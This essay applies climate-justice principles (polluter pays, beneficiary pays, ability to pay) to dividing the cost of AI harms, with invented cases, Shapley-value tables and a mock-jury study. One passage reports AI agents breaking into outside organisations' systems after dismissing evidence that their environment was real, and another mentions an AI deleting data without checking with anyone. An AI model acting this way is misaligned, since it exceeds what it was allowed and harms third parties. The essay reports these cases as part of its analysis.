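# Who should pay to repair AI harms: developers, deployers and beneficiaries

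## The question and the three principles taken from climate ethics

Repairing harm caused by an AI system costs money, and several organisations have usually contributed to the system or earned something from it. How they should share the cost is a question of fairness as well as law. Philosophers who write about climate change have worked for decades on the similar question of who should pay to address a problem that many parties caused, many gained from, and some can afford to fix far more easily than others. They have mostly converged on three principles, which can give quite different answers when the harm comes from an AI system.

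In an invented case, one company trains a general-purpose AI model and sells access to it. A small software firm builds the model into an agent that runs the heating and plumbing of large buildings. A facilities company installs the agent in an office block whose owner wants lower bills. One January night a sensor freezes, and the agent treats the sensor's last reading as current and opens a valve. Water pours through the wall into the bakery next door, ruining two ovens and closing the shop for six weeks, at a total cost of $60,000. The baker has no contract with any of these companies and has never heard of most of them.

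Everyone contributed a little to the baker's loss. The developer's model tended to treat old readings as new, the software firm built no check for that, and the facilities company had switched off the night alarm because it kept waking the staff. The owner had picked the cheapest service, which saved $20,000 a year. Who should compensate the baker?

### The parties, and four meanings of "responsible"

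The company that trained the model is the developer. The software firm is an integrator, which adapts a developer's model or builds it into a product for others. The facilities company is the deployer because it uses the AI system in its own activity, though other deployers offer a system to the public. The owner of the block is a beneficiary, as is anyone else who gains from the system, including investors and suppliers who neither built nor ran it. The developer is also a beneficiary because it earns a fee each time the agent calls the model.

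Real supply chains are longer. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, list chip makers and cloud services, data providers, model providers, intermediaries, user-facing companies, and the users themselves, and note that one firm can fill several of these roles. Deciding who should pay is harder still when anyone may download and run the model. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a business that builds an agent on an open model in a rented cloud. If the agent harms another company, it is unclear which actor should pay.

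People who ask who is "responsible" for the flood may mean any of four things. The first is blame, which is a judgement on conduct, and perhaps the manager who silenced the alarm deserves some. The second is legal liability, which is what a court can order someone to pay under local law. A firm can be liable even if it took every care, and carelessness doesn't always make a firm liable. The third is the duty to carry out the repair. The facilities company can shut the valve tonight, but only the developer can retrain the model. The fourth is the duty to pay for the repair, which can fall on someone who does none of the work.

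The term "remedial duty" covers the last pair, a duty to repair a harm or to bear the cost of repairing it, whether or not one is to blame. Heyward (2021), in *Is the beneficiary pays principle essential in climate justice*, points out that different principles might govern the duty to act and the duty to pay. Blomfield (2023), in *Who is responsible for the climate change problem*, stresses that a remedial responsibility does not entail blame. Following the philosopher Simon Caney, she also notes that a party can meet such a responsibility by paying for work that others do, as rich countries might pay for flood defences in poor ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* adds two questions to the list: who must make sure that everyone does their part, and what kind of agent (a person, a firm, a state) holds the duty.

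Hopkins and colleagues use "repair" only for correcting a harm, "recourse" for stopping it, and "reparation" for compensating the victim. The baker needs all three, since a builder can't give back six weeks of lost trade. In the wide sense of "repair", the cost includes compensation.

### From a treaty phrase to three principles

The climate debate starts from a phrase in Article 3.1 of the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC, *Full Text of the Convention*). Under the article, countries should protect the climate "in accordance with their common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should take the lead. The preamble adds "and their social and economic conditions" to the end of the phrase.

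The phrase means that every country owes something, but they do not all owe the same. It settles little else, and governments have used this ambiguity to defend their own positions. Mittiga (2019), in *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action*, describes how India defended modest targets by pointing to its low emissions per person and its need to grow, while the US Senate gave fairness as one reason for refusing to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions cuts. The dispute has since reached the International Court of Justice, and Rajamani, in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, finds that the court's advisory opinion on climate change resolves some of it.

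Philosophers have tried to turn the phrase into rules definite enough to divide a bill. Mittiga and Blomfield state the same three rules in nearly the same words:

- Under the contribution principle ("polluter pays"), those who caused the problem should pay, in proportion to their part in causing it. For the flood, the developer, the software firm and the facilities company would split the $60,000 according to how much each one's conduct had to do with the water. The owner might owe a little for choosing the cheapest service.
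- Under the benefit principle ("beneficiary pays"), those who gained from the activity that caused the problem should pay, in proportion to their gain. The owner, with $20,000 a year in savings, now owes a good deal more, and the developer owes something in line with its fees.
- Under the capacity principle ("ability to pay"), those most able to pay should do so, in proportion to their means. The developer is by far the richest party in the story and would pay most of the bill, even if its model had worked perfectly.

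In the treaty phrase, "responsibilities" clearly corresponds to the contribution principle and "capabilities" to the capacity principle, but no word clearly corresponds to the benefit principle. Philosophers argued for including that principle, and according to Heyward, most accounts of climate justice still give it less prominence than the other two.

Part of the appeal of the three principles is that each seems easy to measure. Blomfield lists the obvious measures for countries: historical emissions for contribution, the wealth a country enjoys as a result of emissions for benefit, and national income for capacity. She doubts that applying the principles is this easy, and argues that emitters are only some of the parties who unjustly contribute to climate harm.

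Heyward draws a further distinction that is important for AI. A principle can be used to decide who must pay, how much each payer owes, or both. For example, someone might hold that only the firms whose conduct led to the flood owe the baker anything, but divide the $60,000 among them by wealth. This scheme uses contribution to identify the payers and capacity to set their shares. Climate philosophers have built mixed schemes of this sort, and Heyward classifies them by how they combine the principles.

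Separating the question of who should pay from the question of how much also shows where a principle is weak. Capacity is a clear enough basis for deciding how much someone should pay, but an odd one for deciding who should pay. The bank across the street from the bakery could easily pay the whole bill, and so could thousands of other firms that have nothing to do with the agent. Heyward mentions limiting the duty to everyone above some threshold of well-being, but that would still include the bank.

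An argument that works for sharing the cost of wind farms may not work for sharing the cost of a ruined oven. Most of the climate argument concerns the costs of cutting emissions and adapting to warming, which are largely costs of prevention. Paying for AI harms is closer to compensation, which climate negotiators discuss under the name "loss and damage". *Distributive Justice and Climate Change*, a handbook chapter that introduces the same three principles, sets compensation aside as a matter of corrective justice. Heyward treats all these costs together. Mintz-Woo, a philosopher at University College Cork, applies the principles to compensation and also discusses a newer one, "polluter pays, then receives".

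### What earlier writers have carried over to AI

A 2022 article in the journal *AI and Ethics* applied five principles from climate ethics (effectiveness, equality, desert, need and ability) to AI for a different purpose, to assess the responsibility of individuals, as citizens and consumers, for guiding its development in a good direction. The article expressly leaves aside whom to blame or fine when a machine goes wrong. It treats desert as a matter of creating risks because its subject is the future, not existing harm. The five principles do not include benefit as a separate ground for owing something.

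Some of the article's conclusions also apply to repair costs. For example, ability matters under every principle, because nobody can have a duty to do what they cannot do. Other conclusions do not apply, such as the argument that responsibility brings influence, so giving vulnerable groups more responsibility can empower them. That is plausible for steering a technology but not for paying for repairs, because being billed does not empower anyone.

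Work since then has mostly been about steering and governing AI. Hedlund and Persson (2025), in *Distribution of responsibility for AI development*, studied how experts with influence over AI think about the same forward-looking responsibility. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, object to the focus on individuals. They compare scolding people who use AI to scolding climate activists over plastic bottles, and think it lets corporations and governments avoid responsibility. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the treaty phrase, but uses it to divide governance duties among countries.

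The literature on the cost of AI harms is thin. The closest match is Frazier's *Building an AI Superfund* (2024), which starts from a Vermont law that charges the largest emitters of greenhouse gases a proportional share of the state's climate costs. Frazier would similarly have model developers cover part of what the public spends on recovery if advances in AI lead to more cyberattacks, and have large companies that shed workers by adopting AI in a rush help pay for the consequences. This applies the contribution principle to costs borne by a public treasury. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* reaches a contribution view through legal argument. It compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite, where the blaster pays for the damage however careful the work was.

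Capacity appears in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), which proposes dividing liability partly by each actor's resources for remedying harm afterwards. Benefit is rarely discussed, though *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that AI firms may profit from activities that worsen social harms, which could support a benefit argument. Nobody seems to have applied all three principles to the question of who should pay for AI harms.

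### How far AI harms resemble climate harms

AI harms do resemble climate harms. Many parties contribute to them, as in the flood example. The gains from AI are spread about as widely as the gains from cheap energy. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. The gains are also uneven, since more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than a tenth does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The parties' ability to pay also varies enormously, from developers among the richest companies in the world to software firms with a handful of staff.

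Some AI harms resemble emissions. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* describes costs so diffuse that they are hard to trace or price, such as the general rise in security spending when a new model makes hacking easier. Victims and institutions bear most of that cost, and individual attacks may not be traceable to any one developer.

The flood, like many other AI harms, is easier to trace to its source than climate damage is. Greenhouse gases mix in the air, and today's warming results, as Blomfield puts it, from cumulative emissions across the globe since the Industrial Revolution, so nobody can match a particular storm to a particular emitter. The valve, by contrast, has a log, and an engineer could probably establish within a week which system opened it and on what reading. But Hopkins and colleagues point out that AI systems increasingly take in one another's outputs, and that different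 sources can produce the same output, so working backwards from a result may not lead to a unique cause. How traceable a harm is also depends partly on what records the firms chose to keep.

The people involved are also still around. In the climate case, many of those who burned the coal and cleared the forests are dead, and many of the victims are not yet born, a problem Mittiga calls "disappearing perpetrators." Many of those who burned the coal also could not have known what it would do. Writers who want a date after which ignorance is no excuse usually pick 1990, when the UN's climate panel published its first report. AI developers can plead ignorance much less easily. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models. A developer may not have foreseen a frozen sensor, but it can't say that nobody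 had thought about AI agents doing damage. The problem is worse for AI than for climate in one respect, because a small software firm can go bankrupt within months of a disaster, while states rarely disappear.

This changes the balance between the principles. Blomfield observes that defenders of "polluter pays" tend to turn to benefit or capacity for costs they can't assign to polluters. With AI, there is more often a living, solvent contributor who can pay, so fewer costs are left for those other principles to assign. Anyone who wants the owner of the office block to pay alongside the firms that caused the flood therefore needs a direct reason, since they can't argue that there is no culprit to charge.

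Contracts are another difference between the AI case and climate change. No agreement links a Victorian mill to an islander losing land to the sea today, but the developer, the software firm and the facilities company all have contracts with one another. Those contracts may already set out who covers which losses, at a price that reflects the risk. That complicates any moral division of the cost among them, particularly if the stronger side dictated the terms. The baker's claim is unaffected because the baker didn't sign any of these contracts.

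Contributions are easier to compare in the climate case because scientists can convert methane and other gases into a common unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. This gives "in proportion to their contribution" at least a rough arithmetical meaning for emitters. A flaw in training, a missing software check and a silenced alarm have no common unit. An investigator could know exactly what each firm did on the night of the flood and still not know whether the developer's share of the $60,000 is a tenth or a half.

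## Contribution: paying for what one helped to cause

Whether the developer owes a tenth of the baker's $60,000 or half of it matters only if causing harm creates a duty to pay. Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, gives two reasons to think it does. The first is practical: polluters who expect to pay have a reason to pollute less. The second, which he considers more fundamental, is that people are agents who change the world around them, and since they expect to keep the good results of what they do, they should answer for the bad results too. He extends this to groups, arguing that a team member who takes a share of what the team produces also takes a share of the costs it imposes on outsiders.

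The argument about good results fits AI firms rather well. A developer that collects a fee whenever its model does something useful for a customer can't easily disown the model's work when it goes wrong.

### Causing, choosing and being at fault

People can owe repair for harm they helped to cause even if they were not at fault. Miller imagines someone who pours waste into a river, where it is later found to have done lasting damage that nobody could have foreseen. In his view, the polluter still has to clean up or compensate. He allows exceptions where the link between the waste and the damage is very indirect, or where the process that made the waste also greatly benefited the wider community.

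AI developers could try both exceptions. Their causal link to the damage is short, since the model misread a number and the valve opened, even though two other firms stand between the developer and the bakery in the chain of contracts. The appeal to wider benefits is more serious, because AI does bring them. Still, the baker enjoys those benefits about as much as everyone else does, but bears the whole loss of the ovens. Wide benefits may be a reason for the public to help pay, but it is hard to see why they would be a reason to leave the baker with the bill.

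"Causing" also covers several quite different relations to a harm. Zellentin (2018), in *Outcome Responsibility*, draws on Miller and the legal philosopher Tony Honoré to separate three of them:

- Causal responsibility: something about a person figures in the chain of events, but not in a way that reflects their agency. Zellentin's example is a woman whose vintage dress reminds a passing driver of a lost love, so that he crashes. In the flood, it might be a tenant who asked for a warmer office that evening and so prompted the agent to consult the frozen sensor.
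- Outcome responsibility: the harm came out of a choice that the person made as a competent agent, though the choice deserves no blame. Miller's example is a careful gardener whose bonfire, on one unlucky afternoon, sets the neighbour's shed alight.
- Moral responsibility: the harm came out of a choice that does deserve blame. The manager who silenced the alarm may belong here.

The contribution principle requires only outcome responsibility. The gardener took a reasonable risk and lost, but most people would still expect an apology and a new shed. Honoré calls such choices implicit bets. He argues that a system for making people cover their losing bets is fair if it is impartial, reciprocal and beneficial over time, so that those who pay when things go badly also gain when things go well. A developer that earns fees every night that no sensor freezes seems to meet that condition.

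Outcome responsibility alone doesn't create a duty to pay. Zellentin adds that the victim's loss must be wrongful, usually because it infringes a right, as water coming through the baker's wall does. If the baker had instead lost customers to a rival that used AI to set lower prices, the rival would have caused the loss by its own free choice but would normally owe nothing. This makes it hard to apply the contribution principle to job losses, even when AI clearly caused them.

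### Does AI leave nobody responsible?

Many philosophers worry that AI creates a "responsibility gap", in which no one is responsible for some of the harms it produces. On the usual view, moral responsibility requires control over what happened and some ability to foresee it. The engineers who train a neural network often can't predict what it will do in a particular building, and the people who run it there can't see how it works inside. If an AI agent floods a bakery, everyone involved may have lacked both control and foresight.

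Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI harms instead have too many responsible parties. The argument starts from a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think badly of a driver who dismissed this as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks this is because the driver is "strictly answerable", meaning that the child's family can demand an account and he owes them one, even if all he can say is that he took every care and failed.

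A person should pay to repair a harm if they caused it or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. This draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason to do something remains after someone fails to do it. A parent who promised a trip to the beach today and couldn't manage it should go tomorrow, or at least apologise. Likewise, a driver who had reason to avoid hitting someone still has reason, after hitting them, to do the next best thing.

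Kiener then considers the people involved with a self-driving car. Programmers have to build in fail-safes, testers have to try unusual conditions, interface designers have to make warnings clear, and users have to stay alert. If the car kills someone, many of them will have contributed to a type of harm that their role obliged them to prevent. Each of those contributors is answerable, even though others also contributed.

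This convincingly answers the claim that no one is responsible, but it gives the baker less than it may seem to. Kiener distinguishes answerability from strict liability and says that a person who shows due care can avert blame and legal redress. On this account alone, the baker might receive three sincere explanations but no compensation. The duty to pay has to rest on the outcome responsibility that Miller and Zellentin describe. Like answerability, it doesn't require blame, so someone can owe repair even when no one is to blame.

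Kiener also borrows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility is not a pie. If two assassins each fire a fatal shot, each is fully responsible for the death, and a third would not reduce the responsibility of either. But a repair bill has to be divided. If three firms are each fully responsible for the baker's $60,000 loss, they still owe $60,000 in total, so abundance makes it harder to settle their shares. Kiener describes the practical difficulty as a dilemma, because pursuing everyone isn't feasible and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

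Lawyers have a wider notion of a gap. In *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) say a liability gap exists whenever the law assigns liability in a way that doesn't match moral responsibility. That can happen because no one is liable, because the law picks the wrong party (often the person closest to the harm), because several liable parties blame one another until all escape, or because each party protects itself with whichever body of law suits it. Their remedy resembles a legal version of Kiener's abundance. They suggest presuming that everyone in the chain is liable unless a party proves that it owed no duty of care, and allowing partial liability for partial duties. For instance, an integrator that noticed stale readings but couldn't retrain the model could be liable for failing to tell anyone. Custers and colleagues concede that this approach might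 discourage innovation and wouldn't close every gap.

### The plea of ignorance

What people owe is less clear when they didn't know they were risking harm. In *Climatic Justice and the Fair Distribution of Atmospheric Burdens*, Page (2011) raises this as an objection to the contribution principle. Honoré's own account requires that people can choose and can control their conduct accordingly, and people who couldn't reasonably have foreseen a harm seem to lack that control. The principle would then apply only from the date when ignorance stopped being reasonable. Page finds proposals that start as early as 1900, and the usual cut-off of 1990 excludes many billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide. Heyward points out that a scientist had demonstrated the link between carbon dioxide and temperature by 1896 and that the US government received warnings in the 1960s, so 1990 is generous to emitters.

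Simon Caney proposes a middle position between full liability and none, which he calls modified strict liability. Emitters who were excusably ignorant still have to pay if they gained from the harmful activity, but only up to the amount they gained. Bell (2011), in *Global Climate Justice, Historical Emissions and Excusable Ignorance*, defends the same limit on different grounds. Bell argues that people want to act rightly and know that they have to act on imperfect information. Such a person who learned that an innocent act had harmed others would regret it and accept that the gains should go to the victims. Giving up the gains leaves the person neither better nor worse off for having been fallible.

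Heyward agrees that a faultless contributor should owe less than the full cost, but would set the limit by the contributor's means rather than its gain. A decent person who has hurt someone by accident thinks first about the victim, and would do what they reasonably could to help without first checking whether they had gained from the accident. On this view, a contributor who gained nothing would still owe something, a rich one could owe more than it had gained, and a poor one might owe less than others who had gained the same amount. Heyward finds none of these results obviously troubling.

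The disagreement can make a large difference to how much the baker recovers. Suppose that none of the firms behind the flood could reasonably have known of the risk, and that the developer earned a profit of $1,000 from the building, the software firm $5,000 and the facilities company $14,000. Under Caney's and Bell's limit, the baker recovers at most $20,000 of the $60,000 loss. Under Heyward's, the developer alone could easily cover the whole loss.

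Both limits have trouble with AI. The limit based on gain depends heavily on what counts as "the activity". If the activity is running this one building, the developer gained $1,000, but if it is selling access to the model, the developer gained millions and the limit would not reduce what it owes. A start-up that loses money on every customer would owe nothing under either reading, which is an odd result. Heyward's limit handles the start-up better because it depends on means rather than gain. But Heyward objects that full liability treats the ignorant and the knowing alike, and a limit based on means does the same when the developer is very rich. Such a developer can reasonably afford all $60,000, so it would owe the full amount even if it was innocent. Unless "reasonably" means more than Heyward says, the limit protects only contributors of modest means. That may be acceptable if the alternative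 is that an innocent baker pays.

Zellentin gives another reason why AI developers can't easily plead ignorance. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein objects that a risk which played no part in someone's deliberation can't express their agency. Zellentin replies using Joseph Raz's idea that competent people know what they can and can't do reliably. Someone who acts outside this area of secure competence knows that there are unknown risks, which is enough to make the act a gamble. Zellentin's example is large-scale climate engineering, where ignorance of the side effects would be no excuse because everyone knows that nobody understands them. Training a general-purpose agent and releasing it into thousands of unfamiliar settings looks like a similar gamble.

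Events in 2026 weakened the plea further. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems that year. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), its models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. They discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and continued the task.

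How much this proves depends on how specifically one describes the harm. Honoré holds people responsible only for the kinds of harm they should have considered beforehand. No disclosure mentioned frozen sensors, but every developer now knows that an agent can act on a false picture of its surroundings and damage a stranger's property. The broader description seems the right one for a developer, because a developer can take precautions against harms described that way. It doesn't need to think of bakeries to test whether its models notice that information is out of date.

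Ignorance may still excuse some parties. A facilities company with forty staff doesn't read assessments of frontier models, so a court or a philosopher might excuse it for ignorance that would be inexcusable in the developer. Timing also matters, because a flood in January 2026 came before the disclosures, while one in January 2027 would come after them. A new kind of harm could still surprise everybody, though Zellentin's argument about known ignorance would apply to it. Zellentin also warns that charging innovators for every lost gamble could make innovation prohibitively expensive, and prefers that they set money aside in advance, backed by insurance and public safeguards.

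### Measuring each party's share

Even when the liable parties are known, there is no common unit for comparing their lapses. Kiener accepts the philosopher Sara Bernstein's principle that responsibility for a jointly caused outcome is proportionate to causal contribution, but shows that it settles little because contribution depends on what causing means. Two assassins whose bullets are both needed to kill each contribute less than an assassin whose bullet was enough alone if causing means transferring energy, but more if it means making a difference, since either could have saved the victim by not shooting. Nobody can measure the energy that a software defect transfers, so making a difference is the usable idea for AI.

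Lawyers apply that idea through the but-for test, which measures how much of the loss would disappear without one party's lapse. Suppose an AI agent orders perishable stock for a chain of shops. The developer's model sometimes misreads units, and the deployer has left out the check that would catch absurdly large orders. Together these lapses cost the shops $90,000. A user then misses the deadline for cancelling part of the order, which raises the loss to $120,000. No other combination of the three lapses causes any loss.

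The whole $120,000 loss would have been avoided without the developer's defect, or if the deployer had made the missing check. Without the user's error, the loss would have been $90,000, which is $30,000 less. These three differences add up to $270,000, more than twice the actual loss, because the but-for test attributes the whole loss to both the developer and the deployer.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of cooperation, removes the double counting. Imagine adding the lapses one at a time and charging each with the loss that it adds when it arrives. The charges depend on the order, so repeat this for every possible order and take the average. In symbols, lapse *i* has the share

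$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *N* is the set of all *n* lapses, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the loss that the group would cause on its own. With three lapses there are six orders (all sums in thousands of dollars):

| Order in which the lapses arrive | Developer's defect adds | Deployer's missing check adds | User's error adds |
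|---|---|---|---|
| Defect, check, user | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| Defect, user, check | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Check, defect, user | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| Check, user, defect | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| User, defect, check | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| User, check, defect | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 55 | 55 | 10 |

The developer and the deployer each owe $55,000 and the user owes $10,000, for a total of $120,000. The first $90,000 of harm required both the developer and the deployer, so they split it equally. The last $30,000 required all three parties, so each owes a third.

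Miller's story about a camel helps explain why we should average over orders that never happened. Ten travellers hire one camel, and it collapses when the ninth adds her bags. The early travellers can't say that their own bags did no harm, because they could predict that others would load the camel after them. Everyone is in the same position, and the order of loading makes no difference to anyone's share. Miller doubts that this describes climate change, because early emitters couldn't know what their successors would do. It describes an AI supply chain well, because a developer knows that other firms will build on its model and that some of them will forget the check.

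The Shapley value can also divide a loss that the but-for test assigns to no one. Suppose a developer's agent and a script that the deployer misconfigured both wipe the same customer database at the same moment. Either lapse alone would have cost $100,000, so removing one leaves the loss unchanged, and neither party owes anything under the but-for test. The Shapley value averages what each lapse adds to the loss over the two possible orders. Whichever lapse comes first adds the full $100,000 and the other adds nothing, so each party owes $50,000.

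That result is fair only if both lapses helped cause the harm. Suppose the agent wiped the database at eleven and the deployer's script would have wiped it at midnight. The loss from each combination of lapses is the same as before, so the Shapley value still assigns the deployer $50,000. Kiener discusses such backup causes and holds that only the party whose conduct caused the harm is answerable. Anyone who agrees has to exclude the lapses that never took effect before calculating the shares, which leaves the developer to pay all $100,000.

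Another problem is that a party's share depends on how many others were involved. If two firms in the stock order example could each have supplied the missing check, and the loss would not have occurred unless both omitted it, the first $90,000 would have three necessary causes and the last $30,000 would have four. The developer's share would fall from $55,000 to $37,500, though its conduct had not changed. A firm could therefore reduce its share by bringing in another contractor with a chance to prevent the harm.

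For the flood, the method at least replaces an unanswerable question with one that engineers can debate. Suppose the flood would not have happened without both the model's tendency to treat old readings as new and the software firm's missing check. Suppose also that a working alarm would have brought someone to the valve in time to limit the damage to $15,000. The developer and the software firm split that $15,000 equally, and all three firms split the remaining $45,000 equally. The developer and the software firm each owe $22,500, and the facilities company owes $15,000. If the alarm would have prevented all the damage, each firm owes $20,000. If it would have prevented none, the facilities company owes nothing.

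So on these facts the developer's share is three-eighths, rather than a tenth or a half. That figure is only as accurate as the guess about the alarm. With three lapses, the calculation needs eight such guesses, one for each combination (including none of them), and with ten it needs 1,024. It also ignores blame, so an honest slip and a reckless shortcut count equally if they made the same difference. The law often divides liability by relative fault instead, as Colorado's new rule for developers and deployers does.

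### Shares along a supply chain

Climate accountants face a similar problem and have three standard answers. Suppose Norwegian gas heats a furnace in Germany that makes a machine for a buyer in Spain. Extraction accounting assigns the carbon to Norway, which extracted the gas. Production accounting assigns it to Germany, where the gas burned. Consumption accounting assigns it to Spain, where the machine ended up. Each method counts every tonne once, so all three give the same world total but assign responsibility for it differently. National inventories under the climate treaty use production accounting, and so does Page, who counts the emissions within each state's borders.

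One could charge the cost of an AI harm to the firm that supplied the model, the firm whose system was running when the damage happened, or the customer who wanted the service. The physical facts of causation don't settle which of them should pay. Charging the deployer is attractive because its link to the damage is easy to see, but doing so lets a developer sell the same defective model to a thousand deployers without paying for any of the resulting harm.

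Manfred Lenzen and colleagues, in a 2007 article on shared producer and consumer responsibility, proposed a way to divide emissions along the whole chain. Each firm keeps part of the responsibility that reaches it and passes the rest to its customers. The part it keeps is

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{value added}}{\text{net output}}$$

Value added, mostly wages, profits and taxes, is what the firm contributes beyond the goods and services it buys. Net output is its sales outside its own industry. The final consumer takes whatever is left.

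In the flood case, the developer sells $10,000 worth of model access for the building, of which $6,000 is value added, so it would keep 60 per cent of any loss that reaches it. The software firm sells its agent for $40,000, of which $30,000 is value added, so it would keep 75 per cent. The facilities company charges the owner $100,000, half of it value added, so it would keep 50 per cent. If the $60,000 loss starts with the developer, the developer keeps $36,000 and passes on $24,000. The software firm keeps $18,000 and passes on $6,000. The facilities company and the owner then bear $3,000 each.

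The formula has one advantage over the Shapley value. If the software firm split into two companies that did the same work one after the other, the two would together keep the same 75 per cent, and nobody else's share would change. Under a simpler rule in which each firm keeps a fixed half, a firm that split this way would raise its combined share from half to three-quarters.

But the formula doesn't determine where responsibility enters the chain. For carbon, it starts with whoever owns the chimney, but the flood has no such obvious starting point. If the loss starts with the facilities company, because of the silenced alarm, then that company and the owner pay $30,000 each and the developer pays nothing. Somebody has to decide whose lapse it was before applying the formula, and that was the original question. Value added is also closer to a measure of what a firm earns than of what it causes,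 so the formula, though meant to assign costs by contribution, also assigns them to a large extent by benefit. It might be a sensible way to spread costs that no one can trace, but where there is a log of what happened, counting lapses seems better.

### How people divide the blame

In practice, juries and claims adjusters divide fault by judgement. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues studied how 199 people in the United States, acting as mock jurors, did this for harms involving AI. Each participant read two of four short cases, which involved a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a deletion of business data, for a total of 398 records. In the first phase, participants divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system isn't a legal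 person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide it again among the other three. In the third phase, participants learned some of the rules for converting fault into payments, saw on a calculator what each party would pay or receive, and divided the fault once more.

In the first phase, 36 per cent of participants put some fault on the AI in at least one case. They did so more often in the manuscript and deletion cases, which the researchers wrote so that the deployer had helped to cause the harm. Some treated the system almost as an employee with a will of its own. One participant gave it 65 per cent of the fault for deleting important data without checking with anyone.

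One participant first assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. On the second attempt, when the AI was no longer an option, the same participant assigned 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the deployer and 45 to the user. The AI's share had gone to the victim and the user, and the deployer's share had fallen by 10 percentage points. Under a rule that reduces compensation by the victim's own share of fault, the change would cost the victim $15,000 on a loss of $100,000.

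How often fault shifted to the victim or the user depends on the baseline. If the deployer ought to absorb all of the AI's fault, as an employer answers for an employee, then fault shifted in 71 of the 97 records that had blamed the AI, or 73 per cent. If the three remaining shares need only grow in proportion, it shifted in 26 of 95 records, or 27 per cent. The lower figure is safer to rely on because it doesn't depend on the AI's fault belonging to the deployer, and it is still worrying for victims. However, the participants read short descriptions alone and online, whereas a real jury hears lawyers argue about this point.

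Learning the rules on who pays did little to change how participants assigned fault. Some of those rules have sharp thresholds. One is joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect everything from a single party at fault. Participants who learned a threshold rule moved across its threshold in only 10 of 258 records. Those who did tended to cite a new fact and not mention the money. One raised the deployer's fault from 10 per cent to 51, exactly the level that triggered full liability, by assuming that the deployer had promised to keep the data safe, though the case description mentioned no such promise.

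The experiment also tested whether people can apply the contribution principle. Participants first answered yes-or-no questions about each party, such as whether it had helped to cause the harm and whether it could have prevented it. Their answers predicted the order of their fault shares well. In 84 per cent of comparisons in the second phase, the party with more of these features received at least as much fault as the other. But when a participant gave the same answers about two parties, the two shares were within ten points of each other only 37 per cent of the time. People seem fairly good at saying who contributed more but poor at saying how much more, which is a reason to show them something like the Shapley table.

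The researchers treated the developer and the deployer as a single party, reasoning that two companies can settle their shares by contract. An earlier study by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, comes closer to separating those who build a system from those who use it. Its respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm that machines cause, but expected developers to pay more.

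## Benefit: who gains from AI and how the gain is measured

The agent saves the owner of the office block $20,000 a year, and under the benefit principle that saving is itself a reason for the owner to pay. Judging only by lapses would give little reason to charge the owner, who just picked the cheapest service.

### What the principle requires

The philosopher Christian Baatz, whom Heyward quotes, states the principle precisely. If A does something that harms C, and B receives a net benefit from that action, B must compensate C even if B did nothing to cause the harm. B's duty ends when C has recovered the full loss, B has paid out the whole net benefit, or a further payment would push B below a decent minimum.

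Baatz asks B to pay only what A cannot. Simon Caney has questioned that restriction, because if receiving a benefit creates a duty at all, it is hard to see why the duty should begin only when the culprit has died or gone bankrupt. Anyone who agrees has a reason to charge the owner even though all three firms behind the flood are still in business.

Where there are several beneficiaries, each pays in proportion to its gain and never more than its gain. If beneficiary *i* gained *G* and the victim lost *L*, then *i* pays

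$$p_i = \min\left(G_i,\ \frac{G_i}{\sum_j G_j}\,L\right)$$

Suppose the developer, the software firm and the facilities company earn profits of $1,000, $5,000 and $14,000 every year. With the owner's $20,000, the gains come to $40,000 a year. If the flood happens at the end of the agent's first year, all four parties hand over all their gains and the baker is still $20,000 short. If it happens at the end of the third year, the gains total $120,000 and each party gives up half: $30,000 from the owner, $21,000 from the facilities company, $7,500 from the software firm and $1,500 from the developer.

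So the baker recovers more if the agent had been running for longer, even though the running time has nothing to do with the ovens. A defender of the principle can reply that it only determines what beneficiaries owe. For Page, the duty ends once the beneficiary has given up the whole gain, even if the victim has not been fully compensated, and someone else would have to cover the rest on other grounds.

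Heyward describes the duty as surrendering the gain or compensating for it. The difference matters when the gain changes in value. An employee of a developer might receive shares worth $50,000 and still hold them when they fall to $20,000. Surrendering the gain means giving up the shares, while compensating for it could mean paying $50,000. Many AI gains, such as time saved by using a chatbot, can't be surrendered, so only compensation is possible.

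The gain also has to come from the activity that caused the harm. A rival bakery that sells more bread during the six weeks of repairs gains from the flood, not from the agent. Heyward notes that climate philosophers have almost entirely overlooked gains from the damage itself, and suggests that the principle could expand to cover them. A security company whose sales rise because AI has made hacking easier would also gain in this way, and the principle as usually stated would not require it to pay.

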